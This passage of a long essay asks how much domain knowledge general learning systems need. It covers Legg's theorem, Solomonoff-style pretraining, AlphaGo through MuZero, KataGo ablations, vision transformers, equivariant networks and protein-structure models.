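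For a 100-bit program, that factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At a billion billion steps a second, the search would take about 40,000 years even if the successful program finished in one step. If an expert supplies 30 of the 100 bits, the factor falls to 2⁷⁰, and the same computer finishes in about 20 minutes.

So domain knowledge saves far more computation than data. Shortening the chemical law from 10,000 bits to 100 divides the limit on prediction error by 100, but it divides the search time by 2⁹⁹⁰⁰, a number with nearly 3,000 digits. This is the best mathematical support for the version of the claim in which general learning is possible but takes too much computation without domain knowledge.

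However, the factor of 2 to the power ℓ applies to Levin search, which tests programs blindly, and other methods may need far less computation. Gradient descent routinely finds useful settings for networks whose descriptions run to millions of bits, far too long for Levin search to find. It can do this because small changes to a network often improve it slightly, so the search can proceed in steps. We don't know how many useful programs can be found this way.

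A less ambitious approach gives up some universality. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) presented MC-AIXI-CTW, which they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It uses context tree weighting to average efficiently over models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones, rather than over all programs. It also samples possible futures, taking more samples for promising actions, rather than evaluating every plan.

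Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems such as noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, and reported encouraging results. The agent had real generality, because it could learn several games without a separate design for each. But its bias ruled out most of the hypotheses that made AIXI universal. For example, a very short program can count indefinitely, but a model with a short memory cannot learn to do so. The results show that a few general assumptions are enough for small games, but they are little evidence about fields such as chemistry.

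### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on how general a short, computable predictor can be, even with unlimited data, time and storage. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

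In the proof, an opponent has a copy of your program, runs it before every move, and does the opposite of what it predicts, so your program is wrong every time. The opponent needs only your program plus a short instruction to reverse the answer, so the resulting sequence is only slightly more complex than your program. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that learns all sequences up to a high complexity can't be simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a related finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

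This seems to support Hanson's emphasis on many specific tools. Legg's theorem applies even to simple learners that become complex by absorbing data, because his predictors already receive every earlier symbol and still can't learn the information they lack from the sequence.

The missing information is the number of programs of up to n bits that print for ever. Legg built it into a predictor he described to prove that predictors of complexity about n are also sufficient. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts with one that matches the data. Some programs stop printing and never resume, so the predictor needs the number to know how long to wait. For n = 1,000, the number takes about 1,021 bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's extra complexity, and it contains no knowledge of chemistry or of how to recognise faces.

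Legg also proved that the problem disappears for sequences that aren't extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, once n is large enough. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that fits. Anything that people could observe and check against a computer model would very likely be in this class. So the theorem that some sequences require a complex predictor gives Hanson little support, since those sequences would take too long for anyone to generate.

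The short predictor is just as impractical. By the fiftieth symbol, it needs to run up to 2⁵¹ programs for up to 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. Legg notes that his argument also applies to computing time, so a predictor that learns every sequence that can be computed within a given time per symbol must itself need about that much time. This is a good mathematical reason to expect very general prediction to take a lot of computation. But Hanson's argument depends on a different claim, that general prediction takes many separately developed tools, and he has to support that with evidence from real domains.

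Another of Legg's results bears on how AI might improve itself. In any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity beyond which it is impossible to prove that a given predictor learns all sequences up to that level, even when it does. Legg put this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. If so, an AI that designed its successor might have to train and test it, and the speed of those experiments would limit how fast it could improve. But the result concerns guarantees about all sequences up to a given complexity, and engineers have improved language models without such guarantees.

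### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can approximate Solomonoff induction by learning to predict the outputs of many randomly generated programs. A network that did this perfectly would give the same predictions as the weighted vote. The search through programs happens once, during training, so each later prediction takes little compute.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols and trained several kinds of network on about 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted the output of new programs better. The researchers then tested the networks on fifteen artificial tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. Training on random programs made the transformers slightly more accurate on these tasks, but this was transfer only from one kind of synthetic data to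 another.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested whether such training helps with real data. Bloem's random programs were small neural networks with random settings. He fed noise through them, then fed some of the output through further random networks, which adds more structure each time. He trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting strings and tested them on text from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which the transformers had seen.

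Guessing uniformly among 256 possible characters gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Bloem's transformers did substantially better, and larger ones did better still. On the real data they also beat a simple statistical model that used the same passage to predict each character from up to five before it, which is impressive given that they had not been trained on any language. But the transformers did worse than the simple model on most of the artificial tests, and failed a task in which six random bits were followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledges that "universal" slightly overstates what he built.

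He also trained some of these transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux source code. They reached their best performance about a million examples sooner than transformers that started from random settings, but ended up at a similar level. This comparison doesn't count the 20 million artificial examples used in the initial training, which is fair only if many later tasks reuse that training.

Most random programs are uninteresting, so Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained one transformer, the generator, to write better ones. Another transformer, the predictor, learns to predict their output. The generator receives a higher reward for programs that move the predictor further in the direction of its recent learning. The reward is low for purely random bytes, which have no pattern to learn, and for patterns the predictor has already mastered.

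After 512 rounds, the first transformer had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers. A random sample of 164 million programs contained none. With more computation, the second transformer became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA, although neither transformer had trained on any of them. Training on randomly drawn programs improved performance much more slowly.

Cowsik and colleagues also compared their self-play method with training on hand-designed practice data from random grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. Models trained on the grammars did better on text and code, while those trained by self-play did considerably better on images, music and speech. So a little domain-specific structure still beat the more general method in the domains it suited, but helped much less elsewhere.

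In later training on real data, the self-play models needed fewer tokens (the small units into which data are divided) before their improvement levelled off.

| Real data | Starting from random settings | Starting from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sounds | 496 million tokens | 320 million tokens |
| Small photographs | 588 million tokens | 421 million tokens |

That is a saving of about 35 per cent for sounds and 28 per cent for photographs, again not counting the self-play. By the end of training, the performance gap had narrowed considerably. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the saving might shrink or grow at a larger scale.

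Some domain knowledge still entered through the researchers' choices. They used real text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, and they tried several rewards before picking one. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) proposes adding such knowledge deliberately, by selecting data-generating programs based on how well a network trained on their output later performs.

Artificial data can even be a better starting point than real text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes training a transformer first on grids of cells, where a small neural network updates each cell, and then on language. It reports that the grids worked better as the first stage than either ordinary web text or selected educational text. The researchers chose grids within a particular range of complexity, so the result doesn't show that any random computation would work.

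These methods are approximations, and a low average loss can hide serious failures. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) give the example of an otherwise ideal network that guesses at random for 1,000 bits after a certain opening, which begins one sequence in a million. The network's average loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit per sequence, too little for anyone to notice, but a specialist who works only with sequences of that kind would get all 1,000 bad predictions every time.

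Li and Teng prove that if the average loss is η bits above the ideal, the extra error averaged over all environments is at most of order η. In a single environment of complexity K, however, it can be as large as order η × 2ᴷ. They see this as a reason to give models extra training on important but rare kinds of task. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, finds that the problem can be worse for agents, because an agent may choose actions that were rare in training, and the rarity of the actions can multiply with the rarity of the environment. These are worst cases, and a real network's errors may be spread more evenly, but a learner could come very close to the universal ideal on average and still need domain-specific data.

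More computation cannot entirely remove the need for domain knowledge. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one particular world. Training a model on random programs can teach it only the shared structure. This might help the model find the pattern in a table of melting points, but someone would still have to measure the melting points.

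## Games: what happened when built-in knowledge was taken out

Removing domain knowledge from a working system is one way to learn how much that knowledge contributes. DeepMind did nearly this between 2016 and 2019, when it built a series of game-playing programs that each received less knowledge than the one before.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. The program drew on human knowledge in two ways. It studied 30 million moves by expert players before spending months playing against itself (World Economic Forum, 2017), and its designers gave it hand-made input features, such as the number of liberties (empty neighbouring points) a group of stones has. A group with no liberties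 is removed from the board, so this number matters in almost every fight.

AlphaGo chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search. It used one neural network to identify promising moves and explored the positions they led to, spending most of its computation on the lines that looked best so far. A second network estimated who would win from each position.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reports an early test of how much hand-made features help. A medium-sized network trained on recorded games predicted the expert's next move 36.77 per cent of the time. Without its Go-specific encodings and training tricks, its accuracy fell only to 33.45 per cent, so it had learned most of its skill from the games.

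In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used neither the human games nor the hand-made features. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement that for some problems human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". A single network now suggested moves and evaluated positions, starting from random play. Training shifted its suggestions towards the moves its searches had favoured, and its evaluations towards the results of its games against itself. The improved network then made the next search better.

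AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. After 40 days its Elo rating was 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that had played Lee Sedol, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). That gap implies that the older program would win about one game in 4,000.

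But DeepMind had also improved the network and the training method, so these results don't show that removing human knowledge made the program stronger. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the newer methods but kept the human games and hand-made features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so the human knowledge gave no visible advantage by that stage.

Besides its perfect simulator of Go, AlphaGo Zero still had a search method suited to board games and a convolutional network. Convolutional networks fit Go well because a local pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Rotating or reflecting the board also leaves the rules unchanged, so DeepMind could turn every position into eight training examples.

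In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues also removed some of this built-in knowledge from their program, AlphaZero. It didn't use rotations and reflections of the board, which would be wrong for chess because pawns only move forward. It used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, apart from the amount of random exploration. The researchers trained a new copy from scratch for each of the three games.

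| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, generated the games. Nine hours on that many chips is about five years of computing on one.

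Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaZero still had. The most important was the exact rules, which it used to work out each position in its search and to score finished games. Its inputs and outputs also matched the grid of the board, and some inputs tracked information needed for special rules, such as whether a player could still castle. When the researchers replaced the board-shaped output for chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

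AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's search was much more selective, but it also did far more computation for each position. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero estimated that AlphaZero's hardware could do about 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's. He guessed that Stockfish might have done about as well as AlphaZero with that much computing power. The estimate is very rough, since it treats the two chips' operations as equivalent, and Stockfish could not run on AlphaZero's TPUs. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions and kept their chess-specific search, which suggests that each approach had something the other lacked.

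AlphaZero's search still relied on the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a model that the program learned for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three learned parts:

- The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers.
- The second takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the next set of numbers and any immediate reward.
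- The third uses the numbers to suggest moves and estimate who will win.

MuZero plans ahead by applying the second part repeatedly, instead of using a simulator to work out what each move would do. The numbers don't have to describe a board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and results.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, its learned model remained as useful as the real rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The same algorithm set records for average score across 57 Atari games, after 20 billion frames of play. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

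MuZero had no rules inside its search, but it still practised in real games, where the software supplied the legal moves each turn and the result at the end. It could also start a new game at any time, and DeepMind used about 1,000 TPUs to play the board games. The flea-market buyer could learn this way only if someone who knew the rules refereed millions of games.

### What Go knowledge is worth

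The progression from AlphaGo to MuZero shows that a program can do without Go knowledge if it has enough computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) tests how much computation this knowledge saves by putting it back. Wu's program, KataGo, starts from random play and learns without human games, but it has two kinds of help that AlphaZero lacked.

The first is a set of input features, including liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones), areas that the opponent can never capture, and ladders, in which one player repeatedly threatens a capture and the other can't escape. The second is a more detailed training target. AlphaZero learned only who won each game, whereas KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which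 the result alone doesn't reveal.

Wu removed each of KataGo's improvements in turn, trained the program for about two days, and measured how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement removed | Type | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how long the search runs from move to move | General | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then ignoring the bad ones in training | General | 1.25 times |
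| Letting each part of the network use information from the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the ownership of each point | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Go features and two small shortcuts at the end of the game | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

If we multiply the factors, the two Go-specific improvements cut training time substantially, by a factor of about 2.6, but the four general ones cut it more, by a factor of about 3.6.

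The whole program was also much more efficient than this table suggests. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF. If the factor of 2.6 held for the full run, KataGo without its Go knowledge would have needed about 3.6 GPU-years, still only a twentieth of ELF's total.

These figures are approximate. Multiplying them assumes that the improvements don't overlap, and Wu suspects he underestimated their combined effect because several were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. The line between general and Go-specific improvements is also unclear. Wu classes ownership prediction as specific to Go, but he points out that the same idea could apply wherever a result depends on several smaller outcomes, by training the program to predict those outcomes too. Using information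 from the whole board is a general idea, but it suits Go particularly well because some Go tactics link distant parts of the board.

More importantly, every version of KataGo had the rules, a simulator and a network designed for a board. The factor of 2.6 measures only how much some extra Go knowledge saves a program that already has these. It doesn't measure how much the simulator helped, and nobody has a perfect simulator in a field such as medicine.

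Domain knowledge may also make a program more reliable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a program to exploit KataGo, whose latest networks had by then been trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one GPU. According to the paper, KataGo's modifications, which include the hand-made features, protect it from some weaknesses already known in other Go programs. The attack still succeeded, so neither the features nor the huge number of practice games had removed every serious weakness.

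### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many fields, yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and the program had improved. Hanson had also expected progress to depend on components from many specialised companies, but one laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

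Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow domains, but an intelligence explosion in a single system would require that system to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He compared AlphaGo Zero to methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which are also simple, general and better than people at those tasks. Decades of such tools had not produced anything close to a general AI, and programmers still solved most problems with complicated combinations of them. He therefore considered one more simple tool to be little evidence that a few simple tools would be enough for general AI. He thought the complexity of the broadest existing systems would be much better evidence.

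Yudkowsky's view suggested that AlphaGo Zero's design would work in other domains with little change, and it soon did. AlphaZero succeeded with it at chess less than two months after a commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that it would work there. Because fast search and simple evaluation are so effective in chess, the commenter suspected that a chess program might do best with no neural network at all. MuZero later extended the approach to Atari games, where the program had to learn from the screen.

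Hanson's view suggested that success at Go would not quickly lead to broad competence, which was also right for this line of programs. Each copy of AlphaZero or MuZero learned only one game, and none could use its skill at that game to write a letter or plan an experiment.

Language models were much broader systems. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of what Yudkowsky had said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a standard transformer and a great deal of computation, and they outperformed many specialised programs without extra training for each task. A year later, Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its competitors.

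But GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Another commenter had argued in 2017 that any general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from people, because nobody can deduce facts about China the way they can deduce good moves from the rules of Go. So Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how simple a powerful learning algorithm could be, and Hanson about the importance of accumulated content. AlphaGo Zero couldn't settle how much accumulated content matters, because the rules of Go already contain everything a player needs to know.

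Yudkowsky also emphasized the speed, since people had taken centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. A commenter estimated that if 120 million people had each played two games a day for 60 years, humanity would have played about five trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Other commenters objected that strong players learn mainly by analysing positions and solving problems, so the number of games means little. The comparison also reverses if we use one person instead of humanity, because AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many games as one of these players would in a lifetime.

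### Harder games

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in the same discussion that Go has several properties that help this kind of learner: nothing is hidden or random, the number of possible moves is limited, and the winner is always clear. Many other games lack some of these properties, and designers of learning systems often had to put knowledge back in for those games.

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. In 2019 it reached the Grandmaster league, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It first learned to imitate human players by training on about 971,000 recorded games, and its later training discouraged it from straying too far from human play. DeepMind found that versions without human data were far weaker. A good StarCraft strategy may require dozens of correct steps before it helps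 the player win, and a program playing at random almost never completes them.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, after ten months of training. It didn't imitate people, but even with an enormous amount of practice it relied on its designers' guidance about what to practise. OpenAI gave it rewards during the game, called shaped rewards, for things that usually help a team win, such as collecting gold and killing opponents. In an earlier test on a simpler one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI rewarded only winning. Training was about ten times slower, and the program stopped improving at a lower level. OpenAI also restricted the team game to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

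Hand-written programs beat neural networks at the game NetHack in a 2021 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Players of NetHack explore a randomly generated dungeon and have to start again after dying. The best hand-written program had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural one, though no entry came close to finishing the game. The contest lasted only a few months, so it shows which approach worked better in a limited time, but not what neural networks could eventually do.

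DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is the best counterexample from this group. It learns a model of its environment, practises in that model, and uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. One task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making a series of tools and digging deep underground. An OpenAI program had done this in 2022 after training on about 70,000 hours of video of people playing. DreamerV3 found diamonds without human examples.

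DreamerV3 still had some help specific to Minecraft. It received a reward for each of twelve steps on the way to a diamond, blocks broke faster than usual, and it could make an object with one command instead of arranging the ingredients. Like OpenAI Five's, the rewards indicated which intermediate achievements mattered. DreamerV3 needed no human examples or game-by-game tuning, but someone who knew Minecraft still divided the task into steps.

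Domain knowledge can also come from the software around a model. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, finished *Pokémon Blue*, a game that takes people many hours. The model had not been trained specially for the game, but an independent developer had connected it to the game with software that read information from the game's memory and helped it keep track of the map.

### Ten planning problems

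Video games are so complicated that it can be hard to tell why a learner fails. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) used ten much simpler planning domains where they could trace the causes of failure. They wanted a program to practise on small problems and learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that would work on larger ones. In one domain, a robot carries balls from one room to another. The program practised with up to nine balls and then had to move as many as fifty.

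The program learned by reinforcement learning, using a graph neural network, which keeps a set of numbers for each object and updates them by passing messages between related objects, such as a ball and the room it is in. It solved all or nearly all of the test problems in six domains, including larger problems such as those with fifty balls.

In the other four domains, Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for the causes instead of trying another learning algorithm. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. The policy's choices have to depend on whether the vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. This relationship involves a package, a vehicle and a city, but the network can express only facts that can be stated in logic with two variables at a time. More training can't overcome this limit. One version solved 17 of the 22 test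 problems, but its plans were about 77 times as long as the shortest ones.

The training objective caused a second difficulty in Logistics. The network was trained to find the shortest plans, but no compact rule can do that for every Logistics problem, although simple rules can find plans that are good enough. The researchers first gave the network an extra fact, whether each package was in the right city, which let it solve 91 per cent of the problems. They then rewarded it for reaching the goal without going round in circles, rather than for finding the shortest plan. With both changes it solved every problem, with plans only about 11 per cent longer than the shortest ones.

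Grid, where a robot has to find keys and unlock doors, has the same two difficulties. The researchers expected the same changes to work there but had not yet shown that they did. In Reward, where an agent collects items in a maze, the network passed messages only 30 times, so it could not find a path to an item more than 30 steps away. The researchers attributed these failures and the one in Logistics to the structure of the task and the network.

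The fourth failure was in Spanner, where a worker must collect spanners on the way down a corridor before tightening nuts at the far end. The program probably failed because it had trained on too few situations in which the worker had already left a necessary spanner behind. When the researchers calculated the value of every situation exactly, which is possible only for small problems, the learned policy solved all the tests.

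Even in the six successes, people had supplied a lot of domain-specific structure: the objects, their relationships and the effects of every action. The program didn't have to interpret a picture or discover what a truck was. The most recent work that Ståhlberg and colleagues cite is from 2023, so their results are better evidence about this kind of network than about the latest systems.

Logistics is an exception to the claim that more data or computation can make up for missing domain knowledge, because no amount of either would have let the original network represent the missing relationship. The researchers solved this by adding one fact about packages and cities, which was easy once they understood the problem but helps only in Logistics. A network that could relate three objects at once would have removed the same obstacle both in Logistics and in other domains.

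## Vision, proteins, forecasting and mathematics: built-in structure against more data

A game-playing program can generate its own practice games for as long as it has computing power. Researchers have to collect photographs, protein structures and prices from the world, so removing domain knowledge in these fields usually requires more data as well as more computation.

Sutton predicted that this exchange would favour the simpler method in the end. One of his examples was a 1970s speech-recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Entries that used statistical methods and more computation beat entries with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He thought built-in knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and eventually gets in the way. He wanted designers to leave out even simple ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

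About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still relied on human design, but in different places. Image networks used convolution, which people had designed so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn to do this itself would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude". He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the colour a camera records also depends on the light, and the network had no built-in way to correct for that. Someone could collect and label enough images to teach it, but Brooks considered that another way of building in human knowledge.

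Sutton was mainly concerned with knowledge in the algorithm, and Brooks with human effort anywhere in the project, so both could be right about the past. But we can test whether the advantage of built-in structure shrinks as data and computation grow. In many domains, a network's error falls roughly as F/C^γ, where C is the training computation and F and γ are constants fitted to the results. Structure that only lowers F saves the same factor of computation at every scale, while structure that raises γ saves more as the scale increases. If the network without the structure has the higher γ, it eventually catches up, as Sutton would expect.

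### Images

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across an image and does the same calculation at every position. This builds in the same assumptions about local patterns that suited Go, and it leaves far fewer weights to learn. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image needs 50,176 weights, whereas a three-by-three convolution uses the same nine everywhere.

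In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested a network without most of this structure. They cut each image into square patches and gave them to a standard transformer as if they were words in a sentence. The transformer had to learn how the patches were arranged, so it would have done just as well if the patches had been shuffled the same way in every image. Building in the grid of rows and columns didn't improve its accuracy.

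Researchers trained the same large transformer on three collections of labelled images, then tuned and tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Images in the first stage of training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million images, transformers did worse than convolutional networks. With 303 million, the best transformer reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 for a leading convolutional network that used about four times as much chip time. In a separate test on subsets of the largest collection, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar computing power when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million.

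With plenty of data, the transformers matched the convolutional networks' accuracy using a quarter to half the compute, so Brooks was wrong about computation. But they needed far more labelled images, which supports his point that human effort moves into the data. They also kept a little of the convolutional networks' built-in structure, since they processed every patch with the same weights.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put a convolutional network in front of the transformer. At small scale, one such combination scored 84.9 per cent with about half the computation a plain transformer needed to score 84.2 per cent. At much larger scale, both designs scored 87.1 per cent with almost the same computation. This is the pattern Sutton described, in which built-in structure helps early and then stops mattering.

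But the transformers led partly because their competitors were older designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes convolutional networks that compared well with transformers after being updated with some of their design choices. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best network scored 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as the best transformers in their comparison, with similar or less estimated compute. They had optimised their network for the chips they used, so the compute comparison may favour it.

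Smith and colleagues said their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is fair, but the result doesn't support Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way, since convolution had become unnecessary but not harmful. It may have become unnecessary partly because transformers learn much of the same structure. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that trained transformers can respond even more consistently than convolutional networks when an image is shifted or otherwise transformed.

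### Symmetry in physics

The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. Some assumptions from physics hold more strictly. For example, if you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way, or, in symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x) for any rotation g. Once an equivariant network has learned to predict the forces on a molecule in one orientation, it can predict them in every orientation.

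Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one. Both had to predict the motion of simulated objects that fell and collided. Over training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the researchers fitted these curves:

standard transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

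The equivariant transformer's error was about half as large throughout. By these formulas, the standard transformer needs about 21 times as much computation to match it at the smallest budget and about 9 times as much at the largest. If the trend continued, the two would perform equally well at around 10²⁷ operations. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap, so the advantage may not be shrinking, and budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations are a weak basis for predicting results at 10²⁷.

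The saving may also be smaller in practice, because the equivariant transformer used its chips less efficiently. Two networks with the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time.

The equivariant transformer had a larger advantage when examples were scarce, but the researchers could remove it by randomly rotating and shifting the standard transformer's examples on each of thousands of passes. This teaches the symmetry through the data, but someone still has to know that the laws of motion are the same in every direction. Both transformers also had the objects' rigidity built in.

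Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that building symmetry into networks gave an advantage that grew with scale. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Networks with more built-in symmetry had higher scaling exponents, meaning their error fell faster as compute increased, whether compute was measured in operations or hours of chip time. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit.

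A difference in exponents matters more as the target error gets lower. Suppose one network halves its error with every tenfold increase in computation, and another needs a thirtyfold increase. If both start with the same error at the same amount of computation, the second needs 27 times as much computation as the first to halve its error three times, and 729 times as much to halve it six times.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks were small enough to train on a single 40-gigabyte chip. Their network without built-in symmetry was not a transformer, because the transformers they tried were unstable on this task, so a better general network might reduce the gap. Still, their results are good evidence that scale does not always make built-in structure unnecessary.

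A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Building in rotational symmetry does this for molecules, because no correct theory of the forces can violate it. The symmetry is also very general for something built in by hand, since it applies to falling dishes and planets too. So this result is weaker evidence than it might seem that each field needs its own algorithm.

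### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the sequence, had many parts designed for the job. It compared each protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact. It also kept a table of every pair of amino acids and updated the entry for each pair using the pairs that formed a triangle with it, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

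DeepMind dropped several of these parts from AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, AlphaFold 3 works directly with the positions of atoms instead of describing shapes with reference frames and angles specific to amino acids. This lets it handle DNA, drugs and other molecules that aren't made of amino acids, where the old parts were an obstacle because they fitted proteins so closely.

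Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further at Apple and built a protein model from standard transformer blocks.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with related proteins | Central | Reduced | Replaced by a language model trained on protein sequences |
| Table of pairs, updated in triangles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rotational symmetry | Built in | Learned from rotated examples | Learned from rotated examples |
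| Frames and angles for amino acids | Yes | No | No |
| Experimentally determined structures | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 160,000 |

SimpleFold also kept a training objective that scores the distances between atoms, a standard measure of accuracy in this field. More importantly, its largest version learned from nearly 9 million structures predicted by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2, which is more than 50 for every experimental structure. A simple network can learn from AlphaFold 2's predictions without having the specialised parts that helped produce them, but it still depends on those parts through its training data.

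Wang and colleagues compared average scores on two sets of test proteins. A score of 1 means a perfect match to the protein's overall shape. ESMFold, an earlier program, also uses a protein language model but keeps the table of pairs.

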